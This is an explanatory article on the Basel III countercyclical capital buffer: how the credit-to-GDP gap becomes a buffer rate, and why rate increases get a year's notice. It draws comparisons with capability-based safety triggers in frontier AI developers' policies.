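# The countercyclical capital buffer and its announced lead time: lessons for AI policy triggers

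## What is the countercyclical capital buffer, and why compare it with AI triggers?

The countercyclical capital buffer is an international banking rule that lets national authorities require banks to hold extra capital while credit is growing unusually fast, and drop the requirement when a crisis comes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, created it as part of Basel III, the standards it drew up after the 2007–09 financial crisis. The buffer is normally between 0 and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Authorities announce an increase up to twelve months before it takes effect, so they have to recognise the danger well before the losses arrive.

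AI policy has begun to use similar rules. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written policies that tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of dangerous capability, and those safeguards also take time to put in place. These policies are recent, and OpenAI published its first in December 2023. The buffer has been in use for longer and in many countries, and the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page lists the decisions authorities have announced, with dates. Anyone designing a trigger that must fire early can use this record to see how authorities have used the buffer.

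### Capital, minimums and buffers

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mainly the money that shareholders put in and the profits that the bank has kept. The bank lends this money out rather than holding it as a cash reserve. Capital protects depositors because when a borrower defaults, the bank's assets shrink while its debts stay the same, and the loss comes out of the shareholders' stake.

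Suppose a bank has 160 of assets: 80 in business loans, 40 in mortgages and 40 in government bonds. If business loans count in full, mortgages at half their value and government bonds at zero, the bank has 80 + 20 + 0 = 100 of risk-weighted assets. (The real calculation also adds amounts for trading risk and for operational risk, such as fraud.) The bank funds its assets with 146.5 of deposits and ordinary borrowing, 10 of common equity, and 3.5 of other instruments that regulators accept as capital, such as long-term debt whose holders take losses before depositors do.

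Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank must always have common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and total capital of at least 8%. The example bank, with 10% and 13.5%, meets both minimums. The capital conservation buffer, which is permanent, adds 2.5% in common equity on top of the minimum, raising the common equity threshold to 7%. If the national authority sets the countercyclical buffer at its usual maximum of 2.5%, the threshold rises to 9.5%, and the bank's margin above it shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.5.

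Without the 3.5 of other instruments, a bank would need 8 of its 10 in common equity to meet the total minimum. That would leave 2 for the buffers, which is less than the conservation buffer alone requires.

A minimum and a buffer differ in what happens to a bank that falls short. It must never go below the minimum. It may go into the buffer, and the price is a limit on how much of its earnings it can hand out as dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. In the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* the limit tightens in four equal steps as the bank nears the minimum. The countercyclical buffer works by stretching those steps upwards:

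| Share of earnings the bank must keep | Common equity ratio, countercyclical buffer at 0 | Common equity ratio, countercyclical buffer at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5–5.125% | 4.5–5.75% |
| 80% | 5.125–5.75% | 5.75–7.0% |
| 60% | 5.75–6.375% | 7.0–8.25% |
| 40% | 6.375–7.0% | 8.25–9.5% |
| No limit | above 7.0% | above 9.5% |

A bank whose capital has fallen into the buffer range can keep lending and taking deposits as before. The Basel Committee kept the limits light at the top of the range because it did not want banks and investors to treat the buffer as a higher minimum. It also did not want banks to operate in the range during good years to win market share, so supervisors can give a bank a deadline for rebuilding its capital.

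If a recession then costs the example bank 1.5 in bad loans, its common equity falls to 8.5, or about 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, ignoring the small fall in the assets themselves. With the countercyclical buffer still at 2.5%, the bank is in the top band and must keep 40% of its earnings. To escape the limit without raising new equity, its managers have to cut risk-weighted assets by roughly a tenth, to about 89, where 8.5 of equity meets the 9.5% requirement. If many banks do this together, sound firms and households lose access to credit during the recession.

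Suppose instead that the authority cuts the buffer to zero. The line drops back to 7%, and the same 8.5 of equity can carry risk-weighted assets of about 121. The cut only changes what the bank may do with equity it already has, so the authority must have raised the buffer earlier, and the bank must already hold the equity, for a release to work.

### Where the buffer came from and what it is for

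The 2007–09 crisis followed a long credit boom. In the data accompanying the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), credit to British households and companies rose from 103% of GDP at the start of 1999 to 150% in the third quarter of 2007, when the committee says Britain's crisis began. The committee ties the buffer to credit because bank losses can be extremely large when a downturn follows a period of excess credit growth. It argues that these losses weaken banks and damage the wider economy, which causes the banks further losses, so banks should build up extra capital while the risk is growing.

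The Basel Committee published Basel III, which includes the buffer, in December 2010. Its members phased in the buffer between 1 January 2016 and the end of 2018, and the buffer took full effect on 1 January 2019.

The countercyclical buffer is meant to let the banking sector as a whole keep lending under stress "without its solvency being questioned", as the Basel Committee put it in 2010. The minimum requirement and the conservation buffer are meant to keep individual banks solvent. Extra capital may also restrain a boom by making credit more expensive, but the committee called this a side benefit. Despite the buffer's name, it told authorities not to use it to manage the business cycle or asset prices. The committee's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps the same main aim and side benefit in almost the same words. So a crisis that begins when the buffer is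 at zero counts against the policy, but a boom that continues after an authority has raised the buffer does not by itself do so.

Each country chooses an authority to watch credit growth and other signs of system-wide risk and set a buffer rate between 0 and 2.5%. The authority can set a higher rate for its own banks, but other countries don't have to apply the part above 2.5%. Cuts take effect immediately.

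Banks lend across borders, so a rule that applied only to domestic banks would shift business to foreign banks. The committee therefore based the rate on the borrower's country. A bank's requirement is the average of the rates in all the countries where it has private-sector borrowers, weighted by the capital it must hold against its lending in each. If a quarter of that weight falls on a country with a 2% buffer and the rest on countries at zero, the bank must hold extra capital equal to 0.5% of all its risk-weighted assets. The authority in the bank's home country must enforce each foreign rate up to 2.5%, even if it disagrees with the foreign authority's judgement.

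### What an AI trigger is

An AI trigger is a condition fixed in advance, such as a measured capability level, that sets off a stated policy or safeguard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of these policies name capability levels that would pose severe risk without new protections, and the companies compare test results with those levels to decide whether a model has reached one.

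OpenAI provided an example in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

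On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evaluations were from the preceding few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It tightened security around the model and put automated monitors on every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

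Eleven days later, a significant number of those jobs were still waiting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes moving each one into a more isolated computing environment, and estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to the findings about Astra and an earlier security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed there.

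A public authority sets the buffer for all banks in its country, whereas OpenAI wrote the condition, ran the tests and judged the result itself. But timing is difficult in both cases.

### Why the signal has to come early

Neither bank equity nor a secure computing environment appears on the day someone decides that it is needed. The response time is the whole stretch between the moment the danger becomes visible in the world and the moment protection stands:

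response time = data delay + decision time + notice period + any further time needed to put protection in place

Here, "lead time" means the time between a trigger's first signal and the harm it warns of. Protection is ready before the harm occurs only if the lead time is longer than the response time. The Basel Committee's texts use "lead time" for the notice period instead.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that credit figures arrive three months late, the authority takes three months to decide, and banks get twelve months' notice. The total response time is eighteen months. If credit first reaches a dangerous level two years before a crisis, the buffer takes effect six months before the crisis starts. If credit reaches that level only one year before, the signal is still correct, but the buffer would take effect six months into the crisis, when the authority should be cutting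 it. The Basel Committee used the same reasoning in 2010. Because banks would have a year to raise capital, it wanted an indicator that crossed its threshold at least two to three years before a crisis.

In the Astra case, the data delay and the decision took days, and OpenAI gave itself no notice period. Almost all the response time went into building, and the company stopped the affected work in the meantime. Bank regulators have no comfortable equivalent, because banks that stop lending until they have more capital cause the credit shortage that the buffer is supposed to prevent. A developer's pause is also limited, because it holds back only that developer's models.

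Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tries to provide an earlier warning by setting "alert thresholds" below the company's critical capability levels. These thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the margin, which Google calls a "safety buffer", becomes too thin, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. This is effectively a lead-time requirement, although Google doesn't specify a number of months.

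Early signals are less reliable than later ones. A false alarm is a signal that is not followed by a crisis within a stated period, such as three years. A missed crisis is one that no signal preceded. After a false alarm, banks hold equity they did not need, and borrowers may pay more for loans. In a missed crisis, banks take losses and their regulator has no buffer to release. Lowering the threshold for a signal reduces missed crises but increases false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both unless the indicator perfectly separates dangerous booms from harmless ones. The same trade-off applies to triggers based on an AI model's capabilities. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had. A company that acts on that standard accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer models that have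 reached the level.

Under the Basel Committee's framework, authorities set the buffer using what economists call guided discretion. They start from a published indicator, then make a decision and explain it. The indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-term trend. Authorities must calculate the gap, publish it regularly and take it into account, but under the Committee's current guidance it "does not need to play a dominant role" in their decisions.

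## How does the credit-to-GDP gap become a buffer rate?

The Basel Committee set out the calculation in an annex to its 2010 guidance, and its 2026 guidelines still refer authorities to that annex. An authority first divides credit by GDP, then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend to get the credit-to-GDP gap. It then converts the gap into a suggested rate called the buffer guide. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, because the only technical step, fitting the trend, runs in ordinary statistics packages or in Excel with an add-in.

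### Credit as a share of GDP

The first step is a simple ratio:

ratio = credit ÷ GDP × 100

Credit is what households and non-financial companies owe at the end of a quarter. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) defines GDP as the sum of the latest four quarters, so the ratio compares debt with a year's output. (The board is the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.) In the third quarter of 2004, British borrowers owed £1,488.3 billion and GDP was £1,186.5 billion, a ratio of 125.4%.

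The Basel Committee wanted authorities to define credit as broadly as their data allow. The ideal measure includes loans from domestic banks, foreign banks and non-bank lenders, as well as bonds, whoever holds them. If an authority counted only bank loans, the measured ratio would fall when a bank sold £10 billion of mortgages to an investment fund, even though households owed as much as before. If enough banks did this, the guide would drop during a boom. Under the broad definition, such sales don't change the ratio.

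This protects the indicator, but it doesn't stop lending from moving from banks to other lenders. The buffer binds only banks, so a company that borrows from a fund still avoids any cost that the buffer adds to bank loans, while its debt still pushes up the guide for the banks. The committee accepted that banks might therefore have to hold capital because of a boom driven by other lenders. It argued that excess credit can hurt banks whoever supplied it, and for the same reason it applied the rate equally to every bank lending in the country.

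The committee also reported that broad credit predicted banking stress considerably better than narrow credit. However, the European Systemic Risk Board knew of a few ways to calculate the gap that gave better signals in Europe than the Basel method, and these tended to use narrower measures of credit. It kept the Basel method as the common standard, partly because a narrow measure might stop working as finance changes.

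Many countries did not have such broad data when the committee designed the buffer. The British series it listed for its own tests covered sterling lending by banks and building societies. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) compared possible indicators across 36 countries and had to use bank credit for all except the United States. So the case for a broad measure of credit rested partly on reasoning about how lenders would behave once the rule existed, which past data could not test.

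The definition leaves out government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in recessions, so including it would partly cancel the swings the ratio is meant to detect. When Drehmann and colleagues added government debt for the countries with suitable data, their credit indicators missed more crises and gave more false alarms. The committee also left out lending between financial institutions. It acknowledged that rapid growth in this lending can spread losses between firms, but other regulatory work was already addressing that risk.

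### Subtracting the trend

A high ratio is not in itself a warning, since countries with developed financial systems normally carry more debt. The second step therefore compares each country with its own past:

gap = ratio − trend

The committee considered a moving average and a straight line for the trend. It chose the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics, because the filter gives more weight to recent observations and so should cope better with lasting changes in a country's financial system. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, write the method out in full. The filter picks the series of trend values that makes this total as small as possible:

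Σ (ratioₜ − trendₜ)² + λ Σ [(trendₜ − trendₜ₋₁) − (trendₜ₋₁ − trendₜ₋₂)]²

Here *t* is the quarter, and the sums run over the quarters in the data. The first sum grows when the trend differs more from the actual ratio. The second grows when the trend bends more, because the square bracket compares its rise this quarter with its rise the quarter before. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets the penalty for bending. If λ is zero, there is no penalty for bending, so the trend equals the ratio and the gap is always zero. As λ grows very large, the trend approaches a straight line.

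The Basel method sets λ at 400,000, which makes the trend very stiff. Suppose the trend rises by 1 percentage point in one quarter and by 1.1 points in the next. The slope has changed by 0.1. Squaring that gives 0.01, and multiplying by λ adds 4,000 to the total. A 10-point difference between the trend and the actual ratio in one quarter adds only 100, so forty such differences add as much as this one slight bend. With λ at 1,600, the bend would add 16, the same as a single 4-point difference.

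A λ of 1,600 is the usual choice for quarterly data on business cycles, which last roughly two to eight years. The credit gap needs a larger λ because credit cycles are on average about four times as long as business cycles, according to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014). The conventional rule multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio, which gives 4⁴ × 1,600 = 409,600, or about 400,000. With λ at 1,600, the trend would bend upwards during a long credit boom, and much of the boom would not show up in the gap.

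Because the rule raises the ratio of cycle lengths to the fourth power, its result is sensitive to the ratio assumed. If credit cycles were three times as long as business cycles, rather than four, the rule would give about 130,000 instead of 400,000. Two other findings support 400,000: crises in the historical data came about once every 20 to 25 years, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note that this value also produced the gap with the best forecasting performance.

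The filter is also "one-sided", meaning that the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. To find the gap for the first quarter of 1988, an analyst runs the filter on the data up to that quarter and keeps only the last point of the resulting trend. For the next quarter, the analyst adds one observation and repeats the calculation, keeping only the new last point. The official trend is made up of these end points. A two-sided filter would use the whole series at once, so a boom in the 1990s could raise the estimated trend for 1988. No authority could have known that trend in 1988, so a test of the indicator that used it would rely on information from the future.

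Each point on the trend is estimated only from data up to that date, so the trend lags behind the ratio. In *Mind the Basel Gap*, Lof and Jylhä (2019) found that the resulting gap closely follows the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters, with an average correlation of 92% across 43 countries and the euro area. One can therefore tell roughly whether the gap is rising by checking whether the ratio's four-year change is larger than it was a little earlier.

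The two measures move together, but their levels differ. In the committee's British data, the ratio rose by 24 points in the four years to the third quarter of 2006, while the gap at the end was 10 points, partly because the trend carries forward earlier growth in credit. The difference matters because the next step depends on the level of the gap.

### From the gap to the guide

The third step uses a lower threshold of 2 percentage points and an upper threshold of 10:

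- If the gap is 2 or less, the guide is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the guide is 0.3125 × gap − 0.625, in percent of risk-weighted assets.
- If the gap is 10 or more, the guide is 2.5%.

The middle formula is a straight line connecting the other two. The guide rises 2.5 percentage points as the gap rises 8, so each point of gap adds 2.5 ÷ 8 = 0.3125 points. Subtracting 0.625 makes the guide zero at a gap of 2. A gap of 6, halfway between the thresholds, gives half the maximum, 1.25%.

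The committee chose the thresholds by looking at past banking crises, and set the lower one low enough to give banks time to raise capital. It did not estimate how much banks lose at each size of gap. The European Systemic Risk Board called the mapping "ad hoc", but judged that research on the alternatives was not yet advanced enough to justify replacing it.

The British figures in the committee's annex show the calculation at work before the 2007–09 crisis. Britain had no such buffer at the time, so the guide is what the formula would have given:

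| Quarter | Ratio (% of GDP) | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide | Nearest quarter-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q4 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.91% | 1% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% | 1.25% |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.41% | 2.5% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2006 Q4 | 140.9 | 131.9 | 9.0 | 2.19% | 2.25% |
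| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the fourth quarter of 2005, the buffer guide is 0.3125 × 4.9 − 0.625 = 0.906. The last column is included because the guide can take any value up to 2.5%, but EU law requires authorities to set the actual rate in steps of 0.25 percentage points.

The trend moves slowly, but the guide can still jump. Between the first and second quarters of 2006, British credit grew by almost 5% and the guide rose by more than a percentage point. The guide reached its maximum in the third quarter and fell below it in the fourth. An authority that followed every move would have given banks a new target each quarter, and would have lowered the target in the middle of the boom.

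In early 2009, well into the crisis, the guide was still at its ceiling because credit had kept growing, GDP had begun to fall, and the ratio was still far above its trend. An authority following the formula would have kept the full buffer in place when banks most needed a release. The committee therefore told authorities to check what is moving the ratio, and warned that following the guide may be wrong when it has risen purely because GDP has slowed or fallen.

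### What the formula assumes

The annex describes the trend as an approximation to a sustainable average of the credit-to-GDP ratio, based on the country's own history. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis acknowledge that no economic model supports this, but argue that the gap is meant to guide the build-up of bank capital, not to set a target for credit, so it should be judged by whether it gives warning of crises. That is a fair defence of the gap as a signal, but the formula still treats any path the ratio has followed for long enough as normal.

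As an extreme case, suppose a country's ratio has risen by exactly 1 point every quarter since its data began. A straight line fits the data perfectly and never bends, so both sums in the filter are zero and the trend equals the ratio. Credit could go from 100% to 200% of GDP in 25 years while the guide stayed at zero. That may be right for a poorer country whose financial system is developing steadily, because a rule that penalized all credit growth would slow that development. But it is wrong for a country in a long, even-paced boom, and the filter cannot distinguish the two cases.

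Britain was a milder case. From the start of 1999 to the third quarter of 2007, its credit-to-GDP ratio rose by 47.5 points and the trend rose by 26.2, so more than half of the increase counted as normal. The gap also started at −7.3 points. As a result, the ratio rose by 20 points, to 122.7% in the second quarter of 2004, before the guide moved.

The reverse happens after a bust, when the trend still reflects the boom years and the ratio is far below it. In Döme and Sigmund's data for EU countries, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, the median gap was about −17 points and the lowest was −104. A country at −104 could take on new debt worth a whole year's GDP, beyond any rise in the trend, and its guide would still be zero. The Basel Committee calls the trend "a purely statistical measure that does not capture turning points well", and asks authorities to form their own view of how much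 credit the economy can sustain.

The thresholds also rest on the assumption that a gap of 2 or 10 points of GDP means much the same everywhere. In Döme and Sigmund's data, credit ranged from 25% of GDP to 359%. For the gap to reach 10 points, credit has to be 40% above trend if the trend is 25% of GDP, but less than 3% above if the trend is 359%. The committee itself noted that where credit is small relative to GDP, it can grow by a larger percentage before the guide responds.

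A threshold proportional to the trend would have been easy to construct. Drehmann and colleagues divide their gaps for property and share prices by the trend, but leave the credit gap in points of GDP. The committee kept common thresholds because, in its initial analysis, their balance between missed crises and false alarms varied little between countries. It also found no link between the size of the gap and income per head. Measuring against GDP makes some sense, since bad debt does more damage to an economy the larger it is relative to output. But the committee's evidence came from a limited number of crises, and it left authorities free to depart from the guide where the common thresholds fit badly.

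EU authorities can also calculate a second gap with a method that suits their own country better, and use the resulting rate as their official buffer guide. The European Systemic Risk Board asks them to publish the standard gap and its rate as well, and to explain the change. Outsiders can then see how much the national rate differs from the standard one.

### Banks that lend in several countries

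The formula produces one guide per country, so a bank that lends across borders ends up with a weighted average of several national rates.

The committee's data for 2006 can serve as an illustration. The average gap that year was about 8.7 in Britain, 6.0 in France and −8.6 in Germany. Had each authority followed the guide, rounded to the nearest quarter-point, the rates would have been 2% in Britain, 1.25% in France and zero in Germany. Take an invented bank with £400 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which £300 billion comes from lending to private borrowers: £150 billion in Britain, £90 billion in Germany and £60 billion in France. The weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the bank's own rate is

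0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 0% + 0.2 × 1.25% = 1.25%

The bank applies this rate to all £400 billion, including the part that does not come from private lending, and needs £5 billion of extra common equity. The sum would be the same if its headquarters were in Frankfurt instead of London. A German bank can therefore face a buffer requirement while Germany's own gap is deeply negative, because some of its borrowers are in countries where credit is booming.

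Under the Basel Committee's rules, banks must publish the geographic breakdown behind this calculation. A bank's home authority may require it to hold more capital against lending in a foreign country if the authority thinks that country's buffer rate is too low.

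## Why are increases announced a year ahead?

When an authority raises the buffer rate, banks usually have a year before they must meet it, but a cut applies at once. The Basel Committee wanted the notice period to give banks time to adjust their capital plans. A bank can meet a higher requirement by keeping more of its profits, selling new shares or shrinking its risk-weighted assets, which usually means lending less. Profits arrive slowly, and Basten and Koch (2015), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, point out that issuing new equity can take too long to be a bank's first response. With little notice, a bank may therefore have to lend less.

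Suppose a bank has 100 of risk-weighted assets, 10 of common equity and profits of 1 a year, and the authority raises the buffer by 1 percentage point. The bank's managers want to keep the same margin above the requirement, so they need to raise its capital ratio from 10% to 11%. With a year's notice, the bank can keep all its profits and reach 11 of equity without cutting its lending. With three months' notice, it could reach only 10.25 of equity and would have to cut risk-weighted assets to about 93. With no notice, it would have to cut them to about 91.

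The managers could accept a thinner margin instead, but banks generally keep that margin to avoid breaching a requirement by accident. If many banks shrank in the same quarter, the increase itself would restrict credit.

A cut needs no preparation, because the bank already holds the equity, and any delay would prolong the pressure to lend less. When the buffer is fully released, the committee puts no conditions on the freed capital, although supervisors can stop banks from paying it out to shareholders if they think that would be imprudent. The committee also recommends that authorities state how long they expect a release to last, because a bank that expected the requirement to return next quarter would keep the spare capital rather than lend against it. The notice period also helps, because after a cut banks know that any new increase is normally at least a year away.

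### The rules in the EU, Britain and the United States

The committee's standard sets a maximum notice period of 12 months but no minimum. The three main bodies of law that implement it all make 12 months the normal period, but differ in how easily an authority can shorten it.

The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as amended in 2019, requires increases to take effect "no later than 12 months after" they are announced. An authority that gives banks less than twelve months must justify the shorter deadline "on the basis of exceptional circumstances" and publish those circumstances.

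Britain kept this exception when it replaced the EU-derived rules with its own. Under HM Treasury's *Capital Buffers and Macro-prudential Measures Regulations 2025*, the date an increase takes effect "must be 12 months after the day" on which the Bank of England publishes the new rate, "unless an earlier date is justified on the basis of exceptional circumstances". The Bank must also publish those circumstances.

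The American rule, in eCFR's *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, has no such test. An increase is "effective 12 months from the date of announcement" unless the Federal Reserve Board "establishes an earlier effective date and includes a statement articulating the reasons". *Activating the CCyB*, from the newsletter bankregblog, argues that the letter of this rule would let the Board impose an increase in much less than twelve months, but that a very quick increase would go against its spirit. The Board's policy statement, which the newsletter quotes, says that economic conditions may call for an earlier or later date. In the same policy, the Federal Reserve (2016) said it generally intends to raise the buffer gradually.

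The rules for cuts are much simpler. An American cut takes effect the day after the Board announces its final decision, or on the earliest date the law permits if that is later. Under the 2015 version of the *Capital Buffers* chapter of the PRA Rulebook, written by Britain's bank supervisor, a reduction "takes effect immediately". EU and British authorities must also name a period in which they expect no increase, but they can change their minds. Unusually, the American buffer returns to zero after twelve months unless the Board announces that it will keep or change the rate.

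A short notice period is harder to apply across borders. If an authority gives banks less than twelve months' notice, the Basel Committee asks supervisors in other countries to apply the increase to their own banks by the same date "where practical", and otherwise as soon as they can, within twelve months. Domestic banks may therefore have to meet the increase before their foreign competitors do, which gives the authority another reason to give longer notice.

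Because of the notice period, a country's announced rate can differ from the rate its banks must meet. During 2018, authorities in France, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovakia announced positive rates. Yet the ECB (2019) reported that until February 2019, Slovakia and Lithuania were the only euro area countries with a positive rate in force, in both cases because of earlier announcements.

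### How the notice period shaped the trigger

Because increases are announced a year ahead, the committee wanted the gap to cross its lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. With two years, the notice period takes one and the other is left for everything else, including late data, the authority's deliberations and any further increases after the first. But the threshold also had to be high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times.

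The committee checked whether a threshold of 2 points met the first requirement by looking at the gap in each of the five years before past crises. In all nine crises that it classed as very severe, the gap was above 2 throughout the third year before the crisis began. The margin was smallest in Britain, where the gap was between 2.75 and 3.02.

The signal came later in Switzerland. The committee dates the Swiss crisis to the fourth quarter of 2007. The country's gap was below zero from late 2005 to late 2006 and rose above 2 only in the last year before the crisis, peaking at 3.09. The warning was correct, but if an authority had acted on it with twelve months' notice, its first small increase would not yet have taken effect when the crisis began. The committee put Switzerland among the countries whose crises came from their banks' exposures abroad, which a measure of domestic credit is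 not designed to detect.

Some authorities have responded by starting to build the buffer earlier than the gap would suggest. In *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, Denmark's Systemic Risk Council gives two reasons for starting early: data may show risks only after a lag, and an increase takes twelve months to come into force. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) compared 33 countries for Norway's central bank in *The countercyclical capital buffer* and found that six had an explicit policy of building the buffer early: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Lithuania, Norway and the United Kingdom. Starting early also lets an authority raise the rate in smaller steps, each of which is cheaper for banks to meet.

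As another safeguard, the committee recommends that authorities decide on the buffer at least every quarter, because the notice period makes it easy to act too late. If an authority decides only once a year and the danger becomes clear just after its meeting, waiting for the next meeting adds almost twelve months to the response time. Quarterly decisions limit that wait to about three months.

The European Union and Britain both require the quarterly review by law. The British rule used to require a decision "on a quarterly basis", and the 2025 version requires one "at least" that often. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Capital Buffers and Macro-prudential Measures Regulations 2025* (2025) explains that the change lets the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee act between its regular decisions, for instance in a severe stress. Since increases normally need a year's notice,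 the change mostly speeds up cuts.

Authorities can also give banks informal notice. The Basel Committee encourages authorities to publish regular assessments of credit conditions and the outlook for the buffer, so that banks can start planning before any formal decision. This gives banks more time to prepare without lengthening the delay between the decision and the date the increase takes effect.

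### What Britain would have had in 2007

The committee's British figures can also be used to work out how much the notice period would have reduced the buffer in place when the crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, had the requirement existed then. With twelve months' notice, any rate in force by then would have to have been announced by the third quarter of 2006, so later changes in credit could not have raised it in time.

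The size of the buffer then depends on how old the data were when the authority made its decision. The table applies the formula that turns the gap into a rate, rounded to the nearest quarter-point:

| Data delay at the decision in 2006 Q3 | Quarter the data describe | Gap | Rate in force in 2007 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2006 Q3 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| One quarter | 2006 Q2 | 9.7 | 2.5% |
| Two quarters | 2006 Q1 | 6.2 | 1.25% |
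| Three quarters | 2005 Q4 | 4.9 | 1% |
| Four quarters | 2005 Q3 | 4.4 | 0.75% |

With no delay in the data, Britain would have entered the crisis with the full buffer. With data six months old, it would have had half the buffer, and with data a year old, less than a third. The buffer shrinks most between a delay of one quarter and a delay of two, because the British gap jumped by 3.5 points in the spring of 2006.

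A shorter notice period would have helped exactly as much as faster data. With six months' notice and six-month-old data, the authority's last useful decision would have been in 2007 Q1. It would have been based on the gap of 10 from 2006 Q3 and set the rate at 2.5%.

Annual decisions would have left Britain with a smaller buffer when the crisis began. Suppose the authority had perfectly current data but met only in the fourth quarter of each year. The last meeting whose decision could take effect before the crisis would have been at the end of 2005, when the gap was 4.9, and it would have set a rate of 1%. The next meeting would have raised the rate to 2.25%, but the increase would have taken effect a few months after the crisis began.

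These results depend on the authority following the guide mechanically, which the committee never asked for. They also rest on better data than officials had in 2006. Statisticians revise credit and GDP figures, sometimes years later, and the series the committee published in 2010 is a later version than an authority would have had then. The thresholds also benefit from hindsight, because the committee chose them after the crisis from a sample that included it.

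But the result depends heavily on the date of the crisis. If British banks had come under stress one year later, in the third quarter of 2008, every row of the table would show either 2.25% or 2.5%. The formula gave Britain enough warning for a 2008 crisis under all of these delays, but for a 2007 crisis only if the data were almost current.

### Why the gap cannot time a cut

The British gap was 14 points when the crisis began. It dipped slightly at the end of 2007, then rose for five straight quarters to 23.8 in the first quarter of 2009. In the next quarter, the eighth of the crisis, it was 21, still high enough for the full buffer under the guide.

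From the third quarter of 2007 to the first quarter of 2009, British credit grew by 18%, while GDP, measured over four quarters, grew by 4%. Drehmann and colleagues explain why credit often keeps growing in a crisis. Companies under strain draw on credit lines their banks have already promised, and banks hesitate to call in old loans even while they tighten the terms on new ones. Across the recessions in their international data, credit grew faster than inflation more than half the time.

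Drehmann and colleagues found that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were better at detecting stress as it happened. But spreads also gave many false signals, and would often have led authorities to release the buffer at the wrong time. In the committee's American data, spreads would have made the episode around the 2001 recession look worse than the one in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Property and share prices tend to fall back towards their trends long before banks are in trouble, so an authority that relied on them would release the buffer too early.

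This leaves the decision to judgement. The committee suggests that an authority might lower the buffer in step with banks' published losses, or faster if markets show signs of stress. If credit slows without a crisis, the authority can lower the buffer gradually. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found that, as of 2020, most national frameworks gave little guidance on when to release the buffer and much more on when to build it.

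Poor indicators do less harm to decisions to cut the buffer than to decisions to raise it, because a cut takes effect at once. An authority that recognises a crisis a month late can still release the buffer then, but it will have no buffer to release if it recognised the credit boom only when the crisis started.

### What banks do during the notice period

The case for advance notice depends on banks using the time to build capital. They might instead do nothing until the last moment, rush out loans before the higher requirement takes effect, or start cutting lending as soon as the increase is announced. When the committee designed the buffer, there was little evidence about which they would do. Drehmann and colleagues noted in 2011 that research had linked higher capital requirements to less lending, at least by weak banks, but had shown little about whether the same would happen in a boom.

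On 13 February 2013, Switzerland became the first country to activate the buffer, in a form that covered only mortgages on Swiss homes. *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer and the Composition of Bank Lending* (Auer and Ongena, 2019) reports that banks had to hold extra equity worth 1% of their risk-weighted residential mortgages by 30 September, which gave them about seven and a half months' notice. (Basten and Koch give the deadline as 1 September.) In January 2014 the government announced an increase to 2%, with only about five months' notice.

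The cost per loan was small. Basten and Koch give the example of a mortgage of 1 million Swiss francs with the average Swiss risk weight of 40%. The loan raises the bank's risk-weighted assets by 400,000 francs, so the bank has to fund 1% of that, or 4,000 francs, with equity instead of debt. If equity costs 10 percentage points a year more than debt, the bank pays an extra 400 francs a year, or 0.04% of the loan.

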